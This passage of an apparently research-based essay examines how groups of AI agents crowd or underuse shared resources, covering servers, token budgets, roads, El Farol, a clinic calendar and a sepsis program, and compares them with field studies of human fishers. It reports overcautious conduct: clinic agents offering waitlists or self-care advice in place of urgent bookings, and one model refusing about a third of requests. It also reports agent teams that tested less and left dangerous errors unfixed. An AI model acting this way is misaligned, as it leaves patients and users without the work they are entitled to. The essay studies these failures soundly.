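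Sol's agents chose A 74% of the time with common numbers and 73% with different ones. Both figures are very close to the best probability in the benchmark, yet the groups with common numbers did worse than groups that always chose A. This is correlated choice, in which agents choose alike because they share a model, a prompt or a signal. Testing one agent at a time would not reveal it, since each agent's average behaviour looks almost ideal. *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026), a theoretical paper on how identical programs can take different roles, gives the general reason, which is that a random value everyone sees leaves everyone in the same position.

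The other models didn't benefit. Haiku's agents ignored the numbers and always chose A, and Luna's nearly always did the same. Opus refused 72 of the 216 requests that contained a number, so its result is weak evidence of how it would have divided the work.

The same researchers had already found this use of numbers in a different task, described in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026). Four agents each decided whether to take part in an activity, and the group's loss was the square of the gap between the fraction taking part and a target of one-third. If each agent took part independently with a probability of one-third, the average loss would be 0.056. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash often treated the identifier in their prompt as a number and took part if it was small enough. When all four agents had the same identifier, they all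 made the same choice in about nine groups in ten, and the loss was around 0.2, although the average rate of taking part was still about one-third.

Giving agents different identifiers didn't always stop them from making the same choice. Some common formats begin with the time of creation, so identifiers made at the same moment start with the same digits. Agents given these identifiers took part more than 90% of the time. Telling agents to choose randomly and independently helped only partly. With this instruction and a shared identifier, 61% of Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous. Deployed agents often have job numbers and timestamps in their prompts, which could lead them to make the same choice without anyone intending it.

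Explicit rules worked for more models than unexplained numbers did. In the server game, the researchers told agents with a number below 0.22 to use B and all others to use A. Haiku's and Sol's agents followed this rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. A looser rule gave the same instruction to agents with low numbers but let the rest choose. In one test, this rule raised Haiku's output from 6.00 to 7.33 jobs, but Luna's fell from 6.25 to 5.25 because more than half of its free agents also chose B. Even the full rule can't guarantee eight jobs, since the number of agents with low numbers varies from group to group. Given the servers' capacities, a scheduler could guarantee eight by assigning each job to a server. Ezaki and colleagues propose testing an AI coordinator against a simple scheduler of this kind.

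### Switching together without an outage

Agents can also crowd a server when nothing has failed. In a control experiment, server A could process six jobs per round and server B two, and Luna's agents saw the previous round's request counts. In each of the 12 groups, all 16 agents chose A in the first round, and it served six. The other ten all moved to B, which had been idle, and it served two. The remaining eight all returned to A, which served six more, and the last two jobs finished in round four.

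When the researchers hid the counts, rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the work finished sooner. The average job waited 0.83 rounds, compared with 1.25 when the counts were visible. If both servers had been fully used, the average wait would have been 0.5 rounds. The counts were accurate, but they gave every rejected agent the same reason to move at the same time. A shared traffic warning had a similar effect on route choices in the same team's *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026).

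Hiding the counts doesn't always help, because during the outage agents could learn from them that A was working again. With the longer report and no description of how A might recover, Haiku's agents missed 19.8% of deadlines when they saw the counts and 74.0% when they didn't.

Crowding also costs nothing when there is enough capacity or time. Suppose *n* jobs remain, the servers can finish *a* and *b* jobs a round, and there are *h* rounds left. If everybody always chooses A, the number of jobs lost unnecessarily is:

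min(*n*, *h* × (*a* + *b*)) − min(*n*, *h* × *a*)

With nine jobs, capacities of six and two, and one round, the loss is 8 − 6 = 2. With six jobs left, or with a second round, the loss is zero. Haiku's groups matched these predictions exactly. When the researchers reduced A's recovered capacity to three, the success record lowered Luna's output from 4.71 to 3.75 of a possible five jobs, because the share of agents choosing A rose from 36% to 91%.

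### How the servers differ from the lake

The agents sharing the servers left capacity unused while jobs missed their deadlines, unlike the group at the lake, which takes too much and leaves less for later. Greed did not cause this, since each agent had one job and could send only one request per round. Waiting would not have helped, because unused capacity is lost.

The incentives also differ. An agent that overfishes gains at the others' expense, whereas a Haiku agent that moved to server B would have helped both itself and the group. Urging the agents to show restraint would therefore not have addressed the problem, and neither would better information about the server by itself. Telling GPT-4o-mini the sustainable catch was enough to save its fishery, but accurate evidence that server A had recovered only determined which server the agents crowded onto.

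More foresight might not help identical agents either, as Yuan and colleagues argued about the fishery. If all nine expect a crowd at A, all nine may choose B and complete two jobs instead of six. In a cooking game, the same researchers saw identical agents all go to one station while none prepared the ingredients it needed.

The experiment probably overstates how alike deployed agents are. In the last round, the nine agents had identical prompts unless the researchers added a number. Real agents have different tasks and start at different times, which could spread their requests. But Haiku's agents had different numbers and ignored them, so variety in the prompts helps only if the model acts on it. In many real systems, ordinary software chooses the server instead of the agent.

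### Agents with different users

The agents in Paliskara and colleagues' *Worse Together* served different users and had different prompts. In the main comparison they could message one another, but they still did worse than a single agent that served everyone. The study covers 77 scenarios in four settings. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 ran in all four, while two versions of GPT-5.6 and one Qwen model ran in some.

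| Setting | What the score measures | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared API token budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging software changes | Value merged before a release, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
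| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients booked in time, with any displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |
| Personal assistants sharing an order or booking | Cases in which the group honoured one user's special request | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

The scores measure different things, so a 13-point gap at the clinic isn't necessarily a smaller failure than a 34-point gap with the token budget. The causes also differ between settings.

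Many agents that shared the token budget never acted, but this did not save tokens, because the jobs started automatically. In one scenario, four users had a budget of 100 million tokens for 92 jobs that needed 288 million in total. If no agent paused or cancelled anything, the jobs would use about 320,000 tokens a minute and exhaust the budget in a little over five hours, with nearly every job only about a third done. The same budget could have covered all 40 tests for an important launch review and five of another user's ten experiments. Sharing it well required somebody to concentrate it on fewer jobs, rather than agents spreading out as they had to on the two servers.

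Teams had a similar problem with the merge queue, which had too little testing time for all four users' fixes. A single agent merged the more valuable fix first in 97% to 100% of pairs, while teams did so in 19% to 49%. In the hardest scenario, appointing a leader without further instructions lowered the score from 65% to 38% for Opus 5 and from 55% to 44% for Sonnet 5.

At the clinic, the agents were too restrained. Each caller had a separate agent and the calendar was full, so booking an urgent patient meant moving someone's routine appointment. When Opus 5's agents failed, they had usually booked the urgent patient for a later day. Sonnet 5's agents often offered a place on the waiting list or advice on self-care. In scenarios where the medical facts arrived over several calls, the agent responsible had all the facts by its last action in 57% of Opus 5's failures.

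Three extra instructions fixed most of this: don't substitute anything for a same-day appointment, act on information from relatives and other callers, and book before ending the call. Success rose to 95% for Opus 5's teams and 92% for Sonnet 5's. Both rates are higher than the single agents', but the single agents didn't have those instructions.

Information mattered more for the GPT models. When facts arrived over several calls, GPT-5.6-sol's success rate was 93% with one agent and 57% with separate agents. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the rates were 97% and 93%. Direct messages didn't always help. Opus 5's agents did better without them, at 81% compared with 70%, although they could still read one another's notes in the patient records.

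Many of the personal assistants' failures happened because an agent placed an order or booking before it had read a relevant message. In one scenario, four colleagues shared a dinner budget, and one of them wanted only two cheap side dishes so that the others could have proper meals. Across all the scenarios in this setting, the agent placing the order or booking had almost always been sent the special request, but in a third to a half of cases the message wasn't yet in its context when it committed. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a check that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. The group then honoured the request in 73% of Opus 5's cases and 62% of Sonnet 5's, compared with 46% and 30% when the same cases were rerun without the check.

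### Leaving the whole to somebody else

The idle agents in the token-budget setting may have been leaving the overall result to others. People in a group are less likely to act when someone else could, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in teams of Claude agents that shared a goal instead of a scarce resource.

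In one software task, a manager and eight programmers had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch nearly all cases at a cost too low to make this possible, so they had to choose between safety and savings. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when the team wrote the program than when one agent did all the work. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two other models.

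Teams tested the complete program less often than single agents did, noticed fewer of its dangerous errors and were less likely to fix those they noticed. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. They explained much less of the gap in a second software task, a news recommender. Teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote less ethical consulting proposals than a single agent did, but the gap was smaller for most other models.

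Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the tasks. Greater model capability did not consistently make this less necessary. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of the five models on the sepsis task and the smallest, 3 points, on the news recommender.

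## Road and capacity games in which agents expect the crowd

If step 2 of the argument is right and poor foresight causes the overuse, agents that think about the others should do better. Ezaki and colleagues, who ran the two-server experiment, tested such agents in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*. Each morning for 60 days, fifty agents chose between two identical roads to work. Their prompt included an instruction to consider how the other drivers might react to the same information.

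If *n* of the *N* drivers choose a road, each of them needs:

travel time = 20 + 80 × *n*/*N* minutes

The trip takes 60 minutes if the drivers split evenly and 100 minutes if they all take the same road. The roads are a capacity resource, because a jam on one day doesn't slow the next day's traffic.

### One sentence about the other drivers

The agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini without extended reasoning. Each one knew which road it had taken on the previous five days and how long each trip had lasted. It also received one of four traffic reports, and ten groups ran with each report.

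| Traffic report | Average trip (minutes) | Drivers who chose the road that was emptier the day before |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 96% |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 | 69% |
| A tip naming the emptier road | 64 | 54% |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may switch to that road | 95 | 4% |

Fifty drivers who each tossed a coin would average 60.8 minutes, so the tip alone came close to the best that independent drivers could do.

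Without a report, the agents behaved as if nobody else would move. In one run, 29 of the 50 agents were on the slower road on the second day. The next day, all 29 switched to the faster road and 19 of the 21 already there stayed, which put 48 agents on one road. Almost all the agents then switched roads every day, so the jam moved back and forth between the two roads.

With the warning, the agents made the opposite choice but faced nearly the same delay. About 96% of them used one road, and only 7% changed roads on a typical day. In one analysed run, 89% of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. A model's stated reason may not be what caused its choice, but the added sentence made traffic worse in all ten pairs of runs.

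Staying on the crowded road was also a bad choice for each driver. With 47 drivers on one road and three on the other, the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. A driver who switched would be the fourth on the other road and would take 26.4 minutes, saving about 69 minutes. The agents could have worked this out, because the researchers had explained in the prompt that a trip of about 100 minutes means almost everyone is on the same road. None of the ten groups escaped the jam, even when the researchers extended the runs to 100 days.

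The jam lasted only while the agents received the tip and warning. On day 31 of five other runs, the researchers replaced both with the previous day's travel times. Nearly all the agents switched to the empty road that morning and crowded it instead. The swings then shrank, and between days 36 and 50 the average trip took 67 to 74 minutes.

### Other wordings, models and reasoning settings

The size of the effect depended on the wording. A more forceful warning put nearly every driver on one road. One paraphrase of the original warning gave the same 95-minute trips, but another gave 83-minute trips. Adding yesterday's travel times to the warning reduced the average trip to 86 minutes. When agents received only the tip, adding those times raised the average from 64 to 80 minutes because more agents rushed to the emptier road.

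The researchers also tried other models and reasoning settings, with five runs for each message.

| Model | Trip with the tip (minutes) | Trip with tip and warning | Took the recommended road, tip | Took it, tip and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | 65 | 94 | 56% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, low reasoning | 67 | 70 | 69% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, medium reasoning | 62 | 75 | 58% | 21% |
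| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 68 | 78 | 35% | 19% |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning | 92 | 90 | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 | 88 | 26% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78 | 83 | 24% | 13% |

The warning made agents avoid the recommended road in every case except Luna with reasoning, where they already avoided it. Claude's and Gemini's agents also mostly avoided it before the warning, so the warning could change fewer of their choices.

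Reasoning helped GPT-5.4-mini. Its agents still tended to avoid the recommended road after a warning, but enough of them took it to prevent a complete jam. Luna's agents did much worse with reasoning, which is the model's default setting. They apparently expected a crowd even without a warning, since 88% of the reasons they gave under the bare tip in the analysed run mentioned other drivers, compared with 61% for GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning.

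### Warning only some of the drivers

The same warning reduced delays when only a minority received it. Again using GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning, the researchers gave the warning to some agents and yesterday's travel times to the rest. The average trip took 71 minutes when no agents were warned, 64 when 12 of the 50 were, 78 when 38 were, and 95 when all were.

The benefit comes from combining two opposite habits. About 70% of agents that see travel times choose the emptier road, and about 4% of warned agents do. If a fraction *w* of the drivers gets the warning and each group keeps its habit, the two roads are balanced when:

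0.70 × (1 − *w*) + 0.04 × *w* = 0.50

The solution is *w* ≈ 0.30. The real groups did slightly worse than this calculation predicts because their choices still varied from day to day. But different information was enough to make copies of one model act differently. Different numbers had the same effect on some models in the two-server experiment.

### People on the same roads

The researchers also recruited 240 people to play in twelve groups of 20 for 40 rounds, with a bonus for shorter trips. Groups that saw yesterday's travel times averaged 62.0 minutes, and groups that received the tip and warning averaged 61.8. The average would be 62 if all 20 people chose by coin toss. Groups of 20 GPT agents averaged 73 minutes when they saw yesterday's travel times and 96 when they received the tip and warning.

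Many of these people also thought about what others would do. Of the 119 who answered a questionnaire after playing with the warning, 47 said they usually took the other road because they expected people to switch, while 38 said they usually took the road that looked faster. The important difference from the agents was that people disagreed with one another. Only 11 of 120 people took the recommended road on fewer than a tenth of the days, compared with 98 of 100 agents. People's habits were fairly stable, so a group had some members who regularly followed the recommendation and others who regularly avoided it.

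The agents were asked in their prompt to consider other drivers' reactions, but people weren't asked to do so in their instructions, which may explain part of the gap between them.

Another 240 people then shared the roads with GPT agents in 24 groups, all of which received the tip and warning.

| Group | Average trip, agents (minutes) | Average trip, people | Average trip, everyone | People who took the recommended road |
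|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 agents, 15 people | 61 | 61 | 61 | 65% |
| 10 agents, 10 people | 67 | 57 | 62 | 83% |
| 15 agents, 5 people | 80 | 44 | 71 | 91% |

As long as agents made up no more than half the group, people could balance traffic by filling the road that the agents avoided. Five people were too few to balance 15 agents. If all 15 agents take one road and all five people take the other, the agents' trips last 80 minutes and the people's last 40, which is close to what happened.

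People seem to have learned this from their own trips. In the groups with 15 agents, the share taking the recommended road rose from 62% in the first few rounds to 95% in the last ten. People knew some players were AI but not how many, and they guessed badly. When a quarter of the players were agents, they guessed 63% on average.

The group average does not show who bears the delay. If the agents had worked for customers, those customers would have had much longer trips than the people who drove themselves. The researchers raised this possibility but tested it only with imaginary commutes.

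### The El Farol game

The two roads had room for every driver, but in the El Farol game some players have to go without. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) imagined 100 people who each decide every week whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 come. They know past attendance but not one another's plans. A forecast that everyone believes will turn out wrong, because "if all believe few will go, all will go."

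In Arthur's computer simulations, attendance still averaged 60. Each simulated person had a different random set of forecasting rules, so some always expected a crowd when others didn't. Arthur noted that this would fail if every rule predicted low attendance, since everybody would then turn up. Agents that share a model are closer to that case.

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, had three or four agents play the game for 30 to 100 rounds, with room for one or two of them. The agents knew the number of players *N*, the capacity *C* and recent attendance. Each was told to win as many points as possible under this rule:

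| | At most *C* agents go | More than *C* agents go |
|---|---|---|
| The agent goes | +1 | −1 |
| The agent stays | −1 | +1 |

A round in which more than *C* agents go is an overload.

### What random choice would achieve

Mori and Johnson compared the agents with players who each go independently with the same probability *p*. On average *Np* of them go, so average demand equals capacity when *p* = *C*/*N*.

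With three agents and one place, *p* is 1/3. The probability that nobody goes is (2/3)³ = 8/27, and the probability that exactly one goes is 3 × (1/3) × (2/3)² = 12/27. The remaining 7/27, or 25.9%, is the overload rate. With four agents and two places, *p* is 1/2. An overload occurs when three or four agents go, with probability 4/16 + 1/16 = 5/16, or 31.25%.

In the games with four agents and two places, the smaller models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded the resource in 53.8% of rounds. The larger ones (GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) did so in 72.5%.

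This baseline suits an operator who wants to avoid overloads, but the agents were playing for points. Suppose each of the other three agents goes with probability *p*. An agent wins by going if at most one of them goes, and wins by staying if all three go. If exactly two go, it loses either way. Going and staying are equally good when:

(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² = *p*³

This gives *p* ≈ 0.65 and an overload rate of 57%. The smaller models therefore did about as well as independent, selfish players would, and their overload rates above 31.25% don't necessarily indicate poor foresight.

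Only the larger models' result needs further explanation. Four independent agents would reach 72.5% if each went about 74% of the time. At that rate, an agent would win 41% of rounds by staying and 16% by going, so each agent, like the drivers in the jam, would have gained by staying more often.

### How much the bar results can support

Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads to agents that reason alike. If any two agents' choices have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of total demand is:

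variance = *Np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

If four agents each use the resource with probability *p* = 1/2, the variance in the number using it is 1 when they choose independently and 4 when they always make the same choice. Agents that always make the same choice would overload the resource half the time, compared with 31.25% of the time for independent agents.

But correlation alone can't produce an overload rate of 72.5%. An overload requires at least three agents, so if an average of two agents went per round, at most two-thirds of rounds could be overloaded. The larger models must therefore also have gone too often on average. Agents can share this tendency without their choices being correlated from round to round. Warned agents in the two-road game didn't need to copy one another either, since each separately chose the crowded road about 96% of the time.

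The comparison between larger and smaller models is weak evidence. Besides model size, the 43 runs differed in the number of agents, capacity, personality prompts and method of adding randomness, and Mori and Johnson caution that these differences may have affected the result. They give no margins of error, and several of the models were already old in 2026. Another of their results is hard to reconcile with the 72.5% figure. They place 19 of 20 larger-model agents from four-player games in a category whose members contributed to an overload in only 21% of rounds on average. If 72.5% of rounds were overloads, the average agent must have contributed to an overload in at least 54% of rounds.

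Personality prompts made a bigger difference than model size. With three agents and one place, groups of larger models had these overload rates:

| Personality given to all three agents | Rounds with an overload |
|---|---|
| Cautious, prefers to avoid crowds | 25% |
| Does the opposite of what it expects most people to do | 70% |
| Expects recent attendance to continue | 81% |
| Expects the bar not to be crowded | 89% |

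Independent selfish players would each toss a coin to decide whether to go, and would overload the bar in half the rounds. The contrarian agents, which were told to anticipate the others, still did worse. If all three agents expect the others to stay at home, all three go to the bar.

Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) found in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* that 20 agents did not fully solve the problem and behaved more like people. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of one small model play. The group tended to do worse when agents saw more of one another's past choices.

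*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) tested seven agents running on very small, old models such as GPT-2. When there was room for about half the agents or fewer, overloads were rarest if each agent chose independently with probability *C*/*N*. With more room, groups of different models that adapted to their results had fewer overloads. The models only predicted the next attendance figure, and ordinary code turned that prediction into a choice, so the study is poor evidence about agents that reason in words.

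### Why more foresight may not help

Step 2 fits the drivers who had no traffic report, since they rushed to the emptier road as if nobody else would, but it doesn't fit the drivers who were warned. Their report described the likely effect of everyone's choices, and most of the drivers' reasons that were examined mentioned it, yet the average trip was only a minute shorter.

As on the two servers, thinking one step further would not have saved them, because 50 drivers who reason alike would all have moved to the empty road. If every driver chooses one road with the same probability *p*, the expected average trip is:

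60 + 160 × [(*p* − 1/2)² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*]

If all drivers reason their way to the same definite choice, *p* is either 0 or 1 and the average trip takes 100 minutes. The average trip is shortest at *p* = 1/2, which is equivalent to each driver choosing by coin toss.

A defender of step 2 could fairly reply that the warned agents did fail to foresee the outcome, because they expected a crowd on the empty road for up to 100 days and were wrong every time. People who shared the roads with agents noticed which road stayed empty and used it. But the agents kept trusting their forecast even though their own trips contradicted it. Reminding them about the aggregate effect would not correct that error, and here such a reminder caused it.

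A reminder of this kind did help in the fishing game, where all five fishermen can take ten tons each, so agents that reason alike can all reach the right answer. In the road games, half the drivers have to choose differently from the rest. Poor foresight may therefore explain why agents overfish some lakes, but not why they overcrowd a server.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reports the same contrast in a simpler task. Pairs of players answered open questions, such as naming a city, and were rewarded for either matching or differing. When rewarded for matching, copies of the same model gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 31% for people. When rewarded for differing, the copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people. The models often explained correctly that they should pick something obscure, but copies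 of the same model then picked the same obscure answer.

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told agents in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* that they were playing against copies of themselves, and didn't let them communicate. In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly earned more than the game-theoretic benchmark for uncoordinated play, but several smaller models did very badly when the two players had to choose differently. The researchers didn't test Gemini or Luna in larger groups because of the cost. In congestion games with two teams of two or three agents and two options, eight of the eleven smaller models fell below the benchmark.

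Agents that share a real service usually run on several different models. Ballestero and colleagues found that pairs of different models agreed less often than copies of one model, though still more often than people did. Mixing models should therefore help spread demand. Ezaki and colleagues never mixed models on the two roads, so it remains unknown how much variety would prevent a jam.

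## Whether commons games predict how people treat real resources

Economists have asked the same question about people. They measure a game's external validity, the degree to which its results hold outside the experiment, by comparing how people play with how those people, or their communities, treat a real resource.

### Fishers and forest users

Fehr and Leibbrandt (2011), in *A field study on cooperativeness and impatience*, studied Brazilian fishermen who lived mainly from waters open to everyone. They used the size of the holes in shrimp traps to measure restraint, because small holes also catch young shrimp that would otherwise have grown and bred. Shrimpers who cooperated more in the laboratory used traps with bigger holes. More patient fishermen also exploited the waters less. Fehr and Leibbrandt measured patience and overuse separately, whereas Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues inferred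 their models' impatience from the overuse itself. The fishing study is therefore much better evidence that impatience is associated with overuse, at least in people.

Gelcich, Guzman and colleagues (2013), in *Exploring External Validity of Common Pool Resource Experiments*, compared whole communities in Chile, where divers harvest a sea snail called loco. Some divers belong to unions that have exclusive rights to an area of seabed and must enforce a catch limit there. The researchers recruited 30 fishers who belonged to no union and 55 members of six unions. Three of the unions had a good record of enforcing their rules and protecting the stock, and three had a poor one. Fishers outside the unions could legally dive only in open areas, and many poached.

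Groups of five from the same community played 20 rounds on computers, anonymously and without talking. Each player had a quota of 100 snails a round and could take up to 50 more. If *x* is a player's own excess and *X* is the combined excess of the other four, the player earns:

payoff = 10 × (100 + *x* − *X*/2) pesos

Each extra snail earns the player 10 pesos and costs the other four players a total of 20 pesos. If all five players are selfish, each takes the maximum of 50 extra snails and ends up with 500 pesos instead of 1,000. From round 11, the computer inspected two of the five players each round and confiscated the whole harvest of any inspected player who was over the quota. The table shows the average number of extra snails per group, out of a possible 250.

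| Community | Round 1 | Round 10 | Round 11 | Round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unions with a good record | 32 | 97 | 53 | 34 |
| Unions with a poor record | 129 | 238 | 69 | 139 |
| Fishers outside the unions | 184 | 224 | 165 | 215 |

The ranking in the first round matched the communities' records at sea. Inspections restrained both kinds of union at first, but only the good unions stayed near their quotas. Gelcich and colleagues suggest that members of these unions had internalised the rule.

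Trust might explain their restraint equally well. A player who takes 50 extra snails escapes inspection with a probability of three-fifths, so keeping to the quota pays at least as well on average when:

3/5 × (150 − *X*/2) ≤ 100 − *X*/2

This holds when *X* is 50 or less. After the inspections began, the good unions' average excess never rose above 56 for the whole group, or about 45 for any four members. A selfish player who expected that much excess from the others would also have kept to the quota. The game may have measured what fishers expected of their neighbours as much as their own character.

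A difference was also easy to find because the researchers chose unions from the two ends of the scale. A game that separates the best-run unions from the worst might still be useless for ranking the ones in between.

*Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (Rustagi, 2010) compared 49 groups in Ethiopia that each managed a forest. An experiment identified the conditional cooperators, people who contribute more when others do. Groups with a larger share of them managed their forests more successfully, partly because conditional cooperators spent more effort on monitoring. Because the study covered 49 groups, its finding doesn't depend on a contrast between a few extreme cases.

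A follow-up, Rustagi's *The Interdependence of Formal Rules and Civic Capital*, found that good results required both formal rules and civic-minded users. The effect appeared among young broadleaf trees, which cattle eat, but not among conifers, which cattle avoid. If richer soil or better weather had caused the difference, the conifers would probably have benefited too.

### Where the games failed

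Voors, Turley and colleagues, in *Exploring whether behavior in context-free experiments is predictive of behavior*, had subsistence farmers in Sierra Leone play a standard public goods game and take part in a real development project. They found no meaningful correlation between behaviour in the two. *Using artefactual field experiments to learn about the incentives*, a related study near the Gola Forest Reserve, found that different factors influenced people's behaviour in the game, the project and forest conservation. Results from fishing and foraging communities are mixed. Gelcich and colleagues cite a Japanese study in which shrimpers who pooled their income cooperated more in the laboratory than shrimpers who didn't, but also two studies that found no link between behaviour in games and in real life.

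*On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) reports a broader test in London, in which 363 people played seven games about sharing, trust and contributing to a common fund. As participants left a later session, each faced one of five staged requests: to carry boxes, lend a phone, or give money to one of two charities or to the laboratory. Of 48 correlations between game decisions and these behaviours, one was statistically significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance.

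People's decisions in one game tended to match their decisions in the others, so the games measured something, but the study didn't find that it predicted whether people would lend a phone. The study could easily have missed a weak link, since only 44 to 73 people faced each request. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant. Also, nobody in the study was using up a shared resource.

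Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019) added a meta-analysis of earlier studies when they published the work in a journal. About 40% of the correlations between behaviour in the laboratory and in the field were significant, and the average correlation was 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in people's behaviour. The true average may be lower, because researchers are more likely to publish a link than the absence of one.

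The average also mixes very different comparisons. *Searching for the external validity of social preference games* (Navarro-Martinez and Pirla, 2025) reviewed 52 papers from leading economics journals and found 46 real-world settings that researchers had connected with such games. Only 6% of the papers that named any setting mentioned environmental policy. Without an agreed list of settings, researchers can always find an analogy to explain a correlation, or dismiss the lack of one by saying the game was never meant for that setting. Researchers studying language models have the same freedom, since one fishery game has been used to represent API credits, roads and restaurant bookings.

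### What made prediction succeed

*What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?* (Levitt and List, 2007) explains why people behave differently in the laboratory and in the field. In its model, choices depend on money, who is watching, the context of the decision, and how researchers select the participants and tasks. Stakes, time horizons and the available choices often differ too. The Chilean experiment removed several of these differences. Its players were real divers deciding about loco quotas, they earned roughly a day's income, and the researchers did not know who had taken what.

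Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, changed the context of a giving game step by step. Students decided how much of about €5 to give away, and a few days later they walked past a woman collecting for a charity on campus. When the game's recipient was another student, the correlation between giving in the game and donating on campus was 0.21. Replacing the student with a charity left the correlation about the same. It rose to 0.58 when participants also had to earn the money first, and to 0.65 when, in the final version, they handed their donation to a person with a bucket.

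So a game can predict well if it closely resembles the real decision, although the last version was almost the same as the behaviour it was supposed to predict. The improvement was also narrow, since none of the changes helped predict whether the same students would look at information about volunteering, another way of helping a charity.

A commons game can predict how people treat a real resource without resembling it in every respect. In the Chilean game, every round began with the same quota, so overharvesting did immediate harm but didn't shrink the stock for later rounds. That isn't a stock resource by the definitions used for the lake and the server, yet play still matched the unions' records. The Brazilian and Ethiopian studies also succeeded with games that contained no fish or trees. All these games shared a conflict of interest with the real resource, because a person could gain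 by taking more, or giving less, at the group's expense. The agents sharing two servers didn't face that conflict, so there is little reason to expect a test of restraint to predict how well they spread out.

Measuring groups helps for a statistical reason. One decision by one person is partly chance, and chance hides a real relationship. The observed correlation is roughly:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*r*₁ × *r*₂)

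Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, meaning the share of the variation in each that isn't chance. If the true correlation is 0.6 and both reliabilities are one half, the observed correlation is 0.3. Averaging over a whole union or village removes much of the chance variation. A link can also appear without averaging, as Fehr and Leibbrandt found among individuals, but they compared the game with fishing gear that people use every day, whereas the London study relied on a single encounter outside a laboratory.

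A harder problem is that the fishers had years of experience before they played. *Ode to the sea* (Gneezy, Leibbrandt and List) compared two neighbouring Brazilian fishing societies. Sea fishermen, who have to work in groups, trusted and cooperated more in experiments than lake fishermen, who fish alone. The researchers think people absorb the norms their work requires. In Rivera Hechem's *Effects of experience with access regimes*, Chilean fishers played a game described either as an area with exclusive rights or as something close to open access. The exclusive-rights description improved compliance only among members of associations that managed such areas well in real life.

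If people's work shapes how they play these games, their play partly reflects how their community already manages its resource. That makes the games useful for studying fishers, but weaker evidence of what someone will do with a resource they have never shared before.

### Comparing a model's play with its use of a real resource

The human studies compared how people played a game with how the same people treated a real resource. The fishery, energy-reserve and server experiments measured agents only in simulations, so they can't provide that comparison for agents.

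In some ways, the comparison would be easier with models. A researcher can test the deployed agent itself, with the same model, prompt and software, but can't reproduce a fisherman's whole working life in a laboratory. The researcher can also repeat a test a thousand times from the same starting point, so that chance has almost no effect on the game score. This is harder with people, who remember the last round, get tired and sometimes don't come back for the second session.

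Running one model a thousand times gives a precise score for that model, but measuring a correlation requires many different agents. A researcher needs about 400 agents for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14, and about 16 for a correlation of 0.65. Borah tested eleven models and Rehm eight, so even if someone had deployed all of those models and recorded what they did, only a very strong correlation would have been likely to show up.

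Researchers could get more variety by testing one model with many prompts and tools, but they would then have to decide what counts as the same agent. A Chilean diver is the same person in the game and on the boat, but a model may play very differently after a small change to its prompt, as GPT-4o-mini did in the lake game. Researchers therefore need to score the complete configuration of model, prompt and tools, and a developer who rewrites the prompt may have to test it again. Nobody has directly compared whether prompts change models' behavior more than settings change people's.

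Models also lack the fishers' history. A model may have read about overfishing and practised coding tasks in training, but it hasn't spent years sharing an API with the same users. If the human games predicted behaviour because players brought their community's habits with them, that reason doesn't apply to a newly deployed agent. Any prediction would have to rest on the model's training and instructions, which the researcher can at least keep constant.

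Some of the differences Levitt and List identified still apply. Experimenters often use small, cheap models, which may not be the ones companies deploy. The available choices also differ, since a simulated fisherman only picks how many tons to catch, while a coding agent can store an earlier answer, combine several requests into one or switch to another service.

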